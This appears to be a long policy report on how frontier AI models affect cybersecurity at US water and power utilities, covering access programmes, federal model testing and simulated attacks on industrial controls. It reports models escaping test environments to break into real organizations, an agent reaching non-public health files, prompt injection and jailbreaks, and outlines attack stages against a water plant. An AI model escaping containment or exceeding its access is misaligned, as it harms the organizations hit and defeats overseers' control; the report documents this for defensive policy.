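| Specialized | Teams authorized to test systems such as power grids | High-risk tests of critical infrastructure | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

A utility applying for the Defense level needs a paid plan, proof that it is a real organization, and a second login step besides the password. At least every seven days, it must also replace the keys its programs use to reach the model, and the rules tighten again on 15 December. A large power company probably does most of this already, but the imaginary town of 3,000 probably does not. The firm that looks after the town's computers could apply for separate approval to use Claude on a customer's behalf, and the town would then receive only the finished work.

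Anthropic has also tried giving people a model's results without the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has far less chance to misuse it. This would suit a small utility, because its staff wouldn't have to learn to run a model. However, Anthropic's scanning product checks code that the customer owns, and a town that buys a sealed controller rarely has its code.

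### Which states and utilities got in

California and Texas were the first states publicly named in Anthropic's June programme for state and local governments, but they did not receive Mythos through it. The programme's $100,000 credits paid for publicly available models such as Opus 4.8, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program for state, local, tribal and territorial*, and the programme was separate from Glasswing. GovTech's headline wrongly described the credits as a way to test Mythos. They lowered the cost of using AI for defence but did not give anyone early access. Participants also received weekly training, and Anthropic might add places for large local bodies such as water and power districts.

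*Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by October the company had offered frontier models and technical support to more than half the states, though some may have declined or may still be deciding. Since 30 November, verified public-sector security teams have also been able to apply for Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud.

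Even less is public about utilities. The organizations that joined Glasswing in June included some in power and water, and reportedly NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026)). Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Because they are unnamed and came from more than 15 countries, outsiders can't tell how many were American utilities, or whether any of those were small.

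The newest programmes focus on the equipment that Glasswing initially left out. In October Anthropic began working with Dragos, Nozomi Networks, Rockwell Automation and other firms to protect operational technology, sending engineers to work on site. Rockwell makes industrial controllers, so it can patch its own products. Anthropic is starting with a small group of providers and has acknowledged that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

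In September, OpenAI had already promised $1 billion for subsidized models, training and technical support for essential services worldwide. The program's American branch covers local governments, water systems and electricity providers, and includes a pilot with MS-ISAC to train state and local defenders (Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026)).

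### The August letter and its critics

A week before OpenAI made that promise, it and more than 100 other companies and organizations signed the August open letter on cyber defence. Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*, reported that the signatories saw a limited "defenders' window" for repairing flaws that had built up over years. They urged governments to pay for protecting essential services that lack staff or money, coordinate defence across borders and impose consequences on attackers. They also wanted better ways to share threat intelligence that operators can act on.

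The signers asked AI developers for funding, training and hands-on support, and for AI systems that remain traceable when they act on their own. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* reports that they also asked developers to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, but notes that nobody had made specific commitments or set deadlines. That access would come only after an attack had begun, and neither Otto nor Axios lists sharing test results before release among the requests, so the letter seems to support Ahern more on money and access than on seeing test results.

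Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the letter hypocritical. In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter While Fighting to Weaken*, JB Branch, the group's technology policy director, accused the companies of creating the danger, asking the public for help, and paying lobbyists to weaken the laws that would restrain them. Branch argued that if the threat justifies urgent government action, it also justifies binding rules and independent oversight.

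The companies do not appear to have answered directly. OpenAI's $1 billion partly addresses the complaint that they want others to pay, and Anthropic had asked in June for a legal process to govern restrictions on models. Neither step deals with the charge about lobbying. The warning could still be true even if that charge is fair, but the charge is a reason to doubt that the companies alone should decide who gets help first.

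AI developers also have money at stake in choosing who gets early access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos, and that selective access lets both developers sell their strongest models while they consider listing on the stock market. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large projects of this kind. Under the October rules, Anthropic still decides who gets access, and the federal government helps review only the highest level.

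## Why the federal government tests models in one national centre

The company that develops a model chooses what to test and how much to publish, and it also hopes to sell the model. The federal government therefore runs its own tests, mainly at CAISI, an office of the Commerce Department. By October the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The federal government already has some of the test results that state officials are asking for.

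### The case for a single tester

Few people understand both frontier models and computer intrusion well enough to measure how dangerous a new model is. The Next Web reported in May that CAISI had fewer than 200 staff, who also check whether models could help someone make biological weapons. If they were split evenly among the 50 states, each state would have fewer than four. Working in one centre, they can test more models and compare different companies' models on the same tasks.

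Relying on one centre also means that a problem there, such as the removal of its director, can affect the testing of every major American model. Collin Burns left Anthropic to direct the centre, but the White House pushed him out after four days, reportedly because the administration was fighting with the company.

Federal testers can use classified intelligence that states lack. Intelligence agencies may know which systems foreign hackers are trying to enter and how, so testers can test a new model against similar systems. Tests built on that knowledge have to stay classified, because an adversary could learn from them what American intelligence has detected. But few state officials, and probably nobody at a small waterworks, would have the clearance to read the detailed results.

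Testing in one centre also limits the risk of leaks. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards removed, according to Insurance Journal. These versions allow a better test, because a test of the public version of Fable 5, for example, would mostly measure how well its screening worked. But leaking an unguarded model would be more dangerous than leaking the public version, and a leak becomes more likely as more offices have access. If each of 50 state offices independently had a 1 percent chance of leaking access in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 40 percent.

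A single national tester gives developers one set of tests, deadlines and confidentiality terms instead of dozens. The administration also wants federal law to override state AI rules, which would spare developers from following different rules in different states.

These arguments support having one office hold the model and run the tests. They are much weaker as reasons to keep the findings from states, because a warning about one brand of cellular modem does not have to include the model or a working exploit. CAISI could do all the testing and still send every state a short notice.

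### What CAISI has agreed with developers

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

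Under these agreements, government scientists can examine a model before its release and study it afterwards. Microsoft said it would work with them on shared datasets and testing methods, and probe "unexpected behaviors" in its systems. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

The agreements are voluntary, so a company can withdraw at any time, and CAISI cannot delay a release, however alarming its findings. Its influence comes largely from the threat that Congress would pass stricter rules if companies stopped cooperating, though The Next Web points out that this threat is less credible under an administration opposed to heavy regulation.

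The 2024 agreements also did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A state official therefore couldn't count on learning what CAISI had found about a model, even after it was on sale.

### What the June order gives to states and utilities

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gives much of the authority over testing to agencies other than CAISI. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA lead the work on a classified set of hacking tests, while CAISI's parent body, NIST, has a consulting role. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

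A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". News reports often wrongly describe this as 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give the model to trusted partners on 1 March and to everyone in May, federal testers could have it from 30 January. A state outside the trusted group might hear nothing until May, because the order sets no date for telling anyone else.

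| What the order provides | Who may receive it |
|---|---|
| Assessments of a model's hacking ability | AI developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
| Up to 30 days with a covered model | The federal government |
| Early access after that | Trusted partners whom the developer and the government select together |
| Security tools and services, including covered models "where appropriate" | Federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as local utilities |
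| Coordinated repair of software flaws | No list of recipients; AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure may take part |

The order therefore gives states and utilities a role as users of tools, but it does not entitle them to the assessments that Ahern requested two weeks earlier. It also only partly meets his request for early defensive access, because it leaves open whether they would get a covered model before the public does.

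A state could conceivably become a trusted partner. Under the order, the arrangement is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but there are no stated conditions for joining. New York's operations centre and a large city's water department would both seem to fit that purpose. Neither could go to court if officials turned it down, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

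The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on money Congress has already approved, and that it is unclear where the money for expanded services to states would come from. CISA, which has to arrange much of this help, is also short of staff.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The part of the order most likely to reach a water plant is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that has little to do with testing models. The administration launched it on 14 July, and the Treasury runs it with CISA and the Pentagon. The White House (2026) promised that it would handle flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before".

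Participants send in software flaws, many of them found by AI tools. The clearinghouse removes duplicates and checks that each flaw is real, then engineers from industry and government rank the flaws and work on repairs, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Some reports then go to an older platform at Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers and software vendors already coordinate repairs and disclosure. Officials also planned to search for flaws with Mythos and similar models, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

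At the launch, the clearinghouse was already receiving and checking reports of flaws, but its administrators were still building the part a utility would depend on, a way to distribute the information without leaking it. WaterISAC told water utilities in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) that it was taking part and would pass on what it could, and that they could also apply to join directly.

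If Gold Eagle works, the imaginary town of 3,000 might get a notice that the software on its operator's screen has a serious flaw and that a patch is ready. Its contractor could act on the notice without knowing which model found the flaw. The town would still learn nothing about a model due for release next month, because the clearinghouse deals with individual flaws and is separate from the testing framework, as the law firm K&L Gates explains in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

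The firm also noted that the Treasury's statements suggested an early focus on banks, and that by late July the administration had published no guidance on how to take part. Participants relied on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat information, but its latest extension ran only to 30 September. A senior official told reporters that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the law. In August, experts told Geller (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that the government's promises were overblown, though they thought the programme could help organizations decide what to patch first. That help would be useful to a utility with one maintenance contractor and a long list of flaws, even if repairs never reached the promised speed.

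### The June directive against Anthropic

The order rules out using its testing provisions as authority for a mandatory licence. It leaves the government's powers under other laws in place, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

On 12 June, the department issued a directive against foreign nationals' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours. Five Democratic senators set out this sequence in a letter of 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026). The department cited a national security concern without saying what it was, and later accounts described it as a narrow jailbreak.

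Two days later, more than 100 security experts, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Ortutay (2026), in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic*, reported that they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of the experts regularly used other models for the same work. They said China's models were only months behind the best American ones, and warned against taking a strong defensive tool from Americans without good reason.

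If they were right, the directive did little to stop attackers, who could use other models. Advance notice of any one model would also be less valuable, since a state that prepared only for Mythos would be unprepared for others that could do similar damage. CAISI's agreements with five American companies would give no warning of a new Chinese model.

The department began easing the controls on 26 June and lifted them on 30 June. The two sides had negotiated in private for 18 days. A utility that relied on one of the models for its defence would have had no warning of the shutdown and could not have predicted when it would end. The episode therefore weakens one argument for central control, which is that it would give developers and their customers a single clear set of rules.

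### An unpublished framework and its critics

The five senators accepted that the government might sometimes have to restrict a model, but they objected to an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach", which they feared would push customers towards Chinese systems. They gave the example of the Hugging Face break-in, which the company investigated with a Chinese model because American ones refused too many of its requests.

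They wanted Congress to put the process into law. In the meantime they asked nine questions, including which officials decide, whether outside experts can help design the tests, and how a company can appeal. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days. They did not ask about giving test results to states, although in one question they asked how the administration would avoid cutting off operators of critical infrastructure.

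On the day of the letter, a White House official announced that the voluntary hacking tests were ready. The official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The White House invited OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic to discuss the framework the next day. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) noted that the administration had not said whether the companies' customers, who include states and utilities, would see any results.

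CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still secret on 10 September. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for its release under the Freedom of Information Act. The group argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the public should not blindly trust an administration with a record of retaliating against AI companies. Josh Becker, a California state senator whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, supported the suit by filing the *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026).

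The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The National Cyber Director's office sent the refusal in a letter around the end of October. There are good reasons to classify the tests, but it is harder to see why the administration must also hide who receives the results and when, which a state would need to know to plan.

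In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists also criticized the design of the process. The NSA's director helps set the threshold for a covered model and also decides which models cross it, with no outside check. The federation proposed that independent research centres, which already do classified work for the government, assess the standards. It also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. This second proposal may be the most useful of the autumn for states, because a water authority could see whether it qualified and apply before the next model arrived, and the government would not have to declassify any tests.

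Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to expand central testing. In a letter of 13 October they asked the administration to give CAISI more experts and a larger role in setting standards, and to use the national laboratories and the Energy Department as testing sites too. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reported that their list of what to test for included threats to critical infrastructure. The senators would also let universities and qualified companies test models. Developers now choose most of their outside testers, and nondisclosure agreements limit what those testers can reveal.

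Three days after the letter, CISA, the NSA and CAISI published joint guidance for developers. They were responding to incidents that summer in which models from several companies had escaped their test environments and broken into real organizations. The voluntary guidance recommends tighter technical controls on test environments, rules for shutting down a test, and more work with independent auditors (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). It addresses the Republican attorneys general's concern about dangerous tests and part of what the two senators wanted, but it does not specify when states will receive the results.

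### The British arrangement

Britain also tests models nationally, through its AI Security Institute, which examined Fable 5's safeguards. Insurance Journal reported that the institute has an agreement with Microsoft similar to CAISI's. A separate body, the National Cyber Security Centre, advises the operators of essential services. It is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, so its advisers can draw on classified knowledge.

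British advisers also have far fewer operators to reach. A few large regional companies supply most homes in England and Wales, while the United States has tens of thousands of water systems. A national adviser could telephone every large British water company in an afternoon, but American agencies would need states, associations or contractors to pass a warning on. Insurance Journal's account of the Microsoft agreement mentions no arrangement for giving test results to operators, so it is weak evidence that British utilities get those results any earlier than American ones.

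## Why some control-system specialists would fix basic weaknesses first

Some control-system specialists doubt that learning early what a new AI model can do would help a small utility much. State officials, developers and federal testers, who disagree about who should get this information, all assume it is worth having. The specialists say attackers mostly get in through devices exposed to the internet, default or stolen passwords, and unmonitored remote connections. Attackers can exploit these weaknesses without advanced AI, and a utility that has not fixed them gains little from a list of newer flaws.

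Chris Grove, director of cybersecurity strategy at Nozomi Networks, told Axios in May that organizations that add AI to poor security will have "a whole lot of crappy cybersecurity problems to solve". Nozomi sells security for operational technology, so it profits when utilities spend more on their own defences. Grove was also talking about using the models, so applying the objection to test results goes further than Grove did.

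### How intruders get in

The best independent support comes from William Akoto, who studies cyber conflict at American University. *Iranian hackers and America's Achilles heel on water* (Akoto, 2026) describes a familiar sequence. Attackers scan the internet for controllers, operators' screens and outside firms that provide remote access. They then look for a default or stolen password, an unpatched flaw or a badly configured remote service. Once inside, they can change passwords, send commands or try to alter the controller's program. Akoto notes that attackers do not always need sophisticated malware.

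The attacks of July 2026 fit this account. According to a federal advisory that Akoto cites, the attackers reached controllers connected directly to the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses. CISA knew of more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers targeted that month (Kovacs 2026, *CISA*).

Some utilities may not know that their equipment is online. *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a November study by the security company Securin that found hundreds of water controllers open to the internet. Contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realizing. A manager could therefore read a warning about exposed controllers, think it did not apply, and do nothing.

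Attackers can also get in by guessing passwords. WaterISAC has warned of password spraying, or trying a few common passwords on many accounts, against a remote-access product used in the energy and water sectors. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security considers financially motivated criminals the most likely threat to water systems, and they have little reason to mount an elaborate attack when a guessed password will do. This evidence doesn't show what share of break-ins start in each way, so "mostly" remains a reasonable judgement from recent cases.

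### Stolen logins at water utilities

An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords and other login data from an infected computer. *Another worry for water systems* (Starks, 2026) describes a search by the security firm SpyCloud for such stolen data across the water sector. The firm built a database of 66,845 systems registered with the EPA and examined internet domains. It found active exposure at 1,787 of the about 10,000 organizations it ended up analysing, or 18 percent.

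At 258 of those organizations, under 3 percent of all those studied, the exposed data included logins for control or remote-access systems. Those logins are the most likely to lead an intruder towards equipment such as pumps. In another case, one infected device at a smart-meter company held saved logins linked to about 167 utility customers. Those utilities could have followed every password rule on their own computers and still been exposed.

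The stolen data often include session cookies, small files that keep a user logged in. Jason Lancaster, SpyCloud's chief investigations officer, said an attacker can use a stolen cookie to get past multifactor authentication, the second login step that security advisers usually recommend. Brokers sell such data to ransomware crews, and an attacker who can buy a working login does not need an AI model to find a new flaw.

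SpyCloud sells protection against stolen credentials, so it has an interest in making them look alarming, though it disclosed several limits of its study. The study measured stolen logins, not confirmed break-ins, and did not examine control devices. Small utilities were largely missing from the data, perhaps because many have no internet domain of their own. The results therefore apply more to large utilities and their suppliers than to the imaginary town of 3,000. The firm has not done a similar study of another industry, so 18 percent may be typical of other industries too.

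### What the basic measures can and cannot do

Suppose testers discover that a new model can exploit ten unknown flaws in one brand of controller. If a town's controller is on the open internet with its factory password, an attacker can log in without using any of them. Taking the controller off the internet prevents strangers from directly reaching those ten flaws or any that nobody has found yet, and the town can do this without knowing the new model's capabilities.

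Disconnecting a device also works when no patch exists. Securin found that 42 percent of the flaws in American water equipment had no fix, according to Udinmwen. Securin sells help with software flaws and so benefits from a high count, but equipment that outlasts its makers' support is a well-documented problem. A longer list of such flaws would mostly give the operator more reasons to disconnect the device.

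Akoto recommends the measures below. The last column lists some of the problems that would remain.

| Basic measure | What it helps prevent | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Take controllers and operators' screens off the open internet | Direct logins by strangers who scan for devices | Attacks through a remote-access gateway or an operator's computer |
| Replace default passwords | Logins with the manufacturer's password | Stolen passwords |
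| Require a second login step | Logins with a stolen password alone | Stolen session cookies |
| Separate control networks from office systems | Movement from an infected office computer to the plant | Connections that a contractor never recorded |
| Back up controller programs and practise manual operation | Long outages after an attack | The break-in itself |

The main weakness in the argument is in the first row. An operator who still needs remote access has to put something between the controller and the internet, usually a firewall or a secure gateway. That device is then exposed to attackers, and it runs the kind of ordinary software that frontier models are good at examining, such as the OpenBSD system in which Mythos found an old flaw. The basics-first argument is strongest for the utilities that have done the least, but a utility that had followed all the basic advice would still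 have good reason to want early warning that a new model could break into its gateway.

EPA also urges utilities to reduce their exposure to the internet and keep an inventory of their equipment, and it describes many useful measures as free or cheap. It reported directly eliminating 350 vulnerabilities in 2025. Even if each had been at a different utility, this work would have reached about one in 140 community water systems.

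Even when security advice is free, someone has to carry it out. Microsoft's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* repeats an intelligence warning about outdated software and poor passwords, and draws lessons from a pilot in which the nonprofit Cyber Readiness Institute worked with water utilities. The company's summary, *New findings show how hands-on support can improve water sector cybersecurity* (2026), argues for helping utilities in person. Microsoft was among the first companies to get Mythos, so a lack of access to AI does not explain its support for such help.

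Fixing basic weaknesses first is a problem because the work may never be finished. Federal officials reported in 2023 that some water utilities were still using a manufacturer's default password, and attackers were still getting in through exposed controllers three years later. Lasky (2026) argued in *America's Water Systems Are Still Too Exposed to Cyberattack* that technology, regulation and resources had all failed to close the gap in OT security. If states had to wait for every small utility to catch up before seeing test results, they would probably wait through many more generations of models.

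### When utilities install AI themselves

Some utilities are adding AI to their own operations, which can give attackers new ways in. In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from five other countries published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which advises operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. An AI system may need extra hardware, software and connections, all of which an attacker can target. It may also need operating data to be collected in one place, and an intruder could use that data to plan a more damaging attack.

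The guidance also warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. If a utility lets an AI assistant read maintenance emails and change set points, a stranger who cannot log in to the control system might still influence it by sending an email. Language models can also produce false information, and the agencies concluded that these models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for control equipment. The agencies are less concerned about small predictive models, such as one that warns of a failing generator, though these can become less accurate as conditions at the plant change.

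Operators who depend on AI may also forget how to run equipment by hand. Minnesota utilities needed that skill in July, when they shut down their control computers and sent staff into the field. A CISA notice from May 2026 also warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may gain more access than anyone intended, and that it may be unclear who is responsible for what they do.

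On 17 September, New York's Public Service Commission ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI in their operations by 16 November, including how much human oversight each system has, how they test it before use and how staff can override it. The commission said the extent of AI use "remains unclear" and listed hallucinations, configuration errors and cyberattacks among the risks, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. The uses it already knew of included predicting outages and analysing drone images of vegetation, neither of which involves letting AI operate equipment such as circuit breakers.

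An official who presented the order called it "step zero". *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* (2026), by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that an inventory can be accurate when a utility files it and wrong a month later, because vendors keep updating their systems. It gives the example of an OpenAI agent that got into non-public files on an Australian government health site in June. OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice, and a utility will usually know less than the developer about what an agent is doing.

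Public utilities outside New York are adopting AI too. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, is introducing several hundred licences for Google's Gemini and plans to let agents carry out some multi-step tasks alone. It told reporters about forecasting and financial planning but declined to specify which processes the agents would handle.

These risks are a reason for caution about connecting AI to equipment. They are a weaker objection to early defensive access, because a state team can use a model to examine software on a computer that isn't connected to that equipment. They also give utilities their own reason to want test results, since a utility about to install a model may not have the staff to find out how easily hidden instructions can mislead the model.

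### Whether the two efforts compete

Sharing test results would require very little from a small utility, because state analysts would read them. Early defensive access takes more work, because someone has to run the model, check its findings and arrange repairs. Axios reported in May that state and local governments probably lacked the people and money to fix everything such tools would uncover, and that some were not rushing to get the tools. The case for fixing basic weaknesses first is therefore a stronger argument against early access than against sharing test results.

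AI access and basic security fixes can compete for the same public money. Divided among the roughly 40,000 smallest community water systems, the $100 million for AI access in Representative Gottheimer's bill would give each one $2,500 over five years. The imaginary town would probably be better protected if it paid a contractor that amount to find and disconnect exposed equipment than if it spent the money on using AI models. Credits from AI companies don't compete with basic fixes in this way, because turning them down wouldn't give a town more money for a firewall.

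Staff time is harder to divide between basic fixes and AI work. CISA publishes the guidance on exposed equipment, and the June executive order also requires it to help states and utilities obtain security tools and AI models, despite staff cuts. A state team could combine the two jobs by using AI for basic work, such as matching exposed controllers to the towns that own them. A model already on sale might well be good enough for that.

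Help with the basics has grown since the summer. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported rising support for stricter oversight of utilities and more money for them. By late November, a new group was helping rural water utilities in 26 states get free cybersecurity assistance, according to *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026).

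### The states' reply

Ahern's forecast of quicker, easier attacks implies a reply to this argument. If he was right, attackers could use the same old passwords against hundreds of small sites at once. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security told Axios that organizations now have less time to respond once a vulnerability becomes known, and that many are not prepared for that.

Attackers could already do part of this without frontier models. Simple programs have long been able to scan for connected devices and try known passwords, and anyone who gets into a controller can change its password without understanding the plant. Serious physical harm takes more study, because the attacker has to work out which pumps and set points matter, and contractors program each plant differently. A crew that needed a week per plant could prepare about 50 attacks a year. If AI agents could do the studying,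 the number would depend on how many agents the crew could afford to run.

This would make it more urgent to disconnect exposed controllers, so the states' reply partly supports the specialists' case. It also supports sharing test results, provided the tests measure how well a model can work out how an unfamiliar plant operates. A state with those results could tell its utilities whether an intruder with the default password was likely to lock them out of a controller for a day or to change the chlorine dose.

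## Can today's models attack industrial control systems?

There is little public evidence on how far an AI model could get inside a water plant. The best evidence comes from a British test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on industrial controls without human help in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model is publicly known to have done this, although several can take over simulated office networks. Nobody appears to have published a test against a working plant, or against the devices that keep its equipment within safe limits.

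### The stages of an attack on a physical process

An intruder who has stolen an email password and wants to raise the chlorine dose in the imaginary town of 3,000 must still find a computer that can reach the treatment plant and work out which of the many values in the PLC sets the dose. After changing that value, they must keep the alarm from alerting the operator. The attack may still fail because the dosing pump is too small to deliver a dangerous amount.

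| Stage | What the intruder has to do | Public tests of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the office network | Get into an ordinary computer with a stolen login or through a software flaw | Many tests of finding and exploiting flaws |
| Reaching the control network | Move from office computers to those that can command equipment | Simulated networks, including one with industrial controls |
| Understanding the process | Learn what each pump, valve and set point does | No separate score, though industrial simulations probably involve some of this |
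| Causing an effect | Stop, start or damage equipment | One industrial range, one simulated water plant and a laboratory test on controllers |
| Defeating safety devices | Get past independent alarms, relays and mechanical limits | Apparently none |

Many attacks need only part of this sequence. The attackers of July 2026, for example, reached exposed controllers and could change the passwords without understanding the plant. An AI model would help attackers more if the utility had disconnected its controllers from the internet, or if they wanted to make the water unsafe.

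### The British industrial range

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. The model starts with access to the network, so these tests do not measure how well it could break in. AISI's experts build each range with weaknesses common in real organizations, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and arrange them into a path to a goal. The model has to find and follow that path without human help.

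One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's office network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The industrial range, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Mythos Preview at first failed the Cooling Tower range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that the model had got stuck in the parts of the range made up of ordinary computers. The failure was therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack control equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of the same model had completed the range. AISI noted that abilities can jump like this without a new release, so a state that watched only for new model names would have missed the change.

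Anthropic published AISI's next results in July, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | The Last Ones (office network) | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos 5 | Similar to Opus 5 | Not completed |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | 8 of 10 | Not completed; 3 of 5 checkpoints at best |

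Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent. Even a 7 percent rate could be useful to criminals who do not care which town they hit. At 30 percent, a crew that attacked 50 equally weak plants would expect to succeed at 15.

Such a crew could probably afford the computing. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, which would cost at most $4,000 at the prices in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its newest public model. The actual cost would probably be much lower, because an AI agent reads far more text than it writes and Anthropic charges less for reading. The crew would still have to get past Fable's safeguards, and real plants differ from one another more than 50 copies of a test range would.

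Mythos 5 is better than Opus 5 at building exploits and modestly better than Mythos Preview, but it completed fewer steps on average than either of them on Cooling Tower, the industrial range. This could be due to luck or to which versions AISI received, but it is a reason to doubt that general hacking scores predict a model's performance against control equipment. It also provides some of the evidence missing from Ahern's testimony for giving the states a say in what testers try.

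AISI drew "no strong conclusion" about whether Opus 5 could attack operational technology unaided. It judged with more confidence that Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could all attack a small, weakly protected company network, like those in many town halls, once inside it.

A third range, "Doing Life", resembles The Last Ones but adds basic defences. Every machine has antivirus software, the older and less secure protocols are off, and computers sign their messages so that nobody can alter them on the way. By July no model had completed it, though Opus 5 once reached step 22 of 23 and both Mythos models had reached step 21. This supports the specialists who want utilities to fix basic weaknesses first, but it also suggests that these measures may not be enough for long.

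### A simulated water plant and a laboratory controller

AISI's ranges measure what a model can do alone. A skilled attacker would probably work alongside the model, correcting its mistakes and supplying knowledge it lacks. Two American experiments are closer to that situation.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an Energy Department laboratory, worked with Anthropic on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Its researchers used Claude to attack the simulated plant in far less time than a human expert would have needed. PNNL (2026) describes the agent they built for this, called ALOHA, as a tool for defenders. ALOHA helps reconstruct newly reported attacks, which the researchers then run against a system's defences to see what needs to change.

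The experiment was a proof of concept for this kind of defence. It shows that a model can speed up experts' work on an attack against a water plant, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded on Cooling Tower unaided. Starting from a report is also easier than inventing an attack on an unfamiliar plant. But criminals can read published reports too, so faster reconstruction could help them copy an attack sooner after it becomes public.

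Researchers at the security firm Forescout tested a smaller part of an attack, using Claude to adapt an exploit for a known flaw in one PLC to work on another device, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. The flaw let an attacker run their own code on the controller without logging in. The researchers said AI could make such attacks easier, but significant hurdles remained before anyone could repeat this one without human guidance.

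The variety of equipment in use has given small utilities some protection, because an attacker who wrote an exploit for one brand of controller used to need more skilled work to adapt it to another. If a model does much of that work, an unusual controller protects a town less than it did. Forescout sells security for connected devices, so it benefits from concern about them, and one successful adaptation does not show how often a model would succeed.

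Neither experiment measured how well a model can understand an unfamiliar plant. A real intrusion at a water utility in Mexico provides some evidence. The security firm Dragos found that Claude had quickly identified control equipment for the attackers (reported by Cybersecurity Dive). An intruder would still have to learn how the equipment affects the process, for example what would happen to the water if a particular valve closed.

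### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Far more tests cover ordinary software than industrial controls. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Some critics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating the model's cyber capabilities, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and had been released without leading to a disaster.

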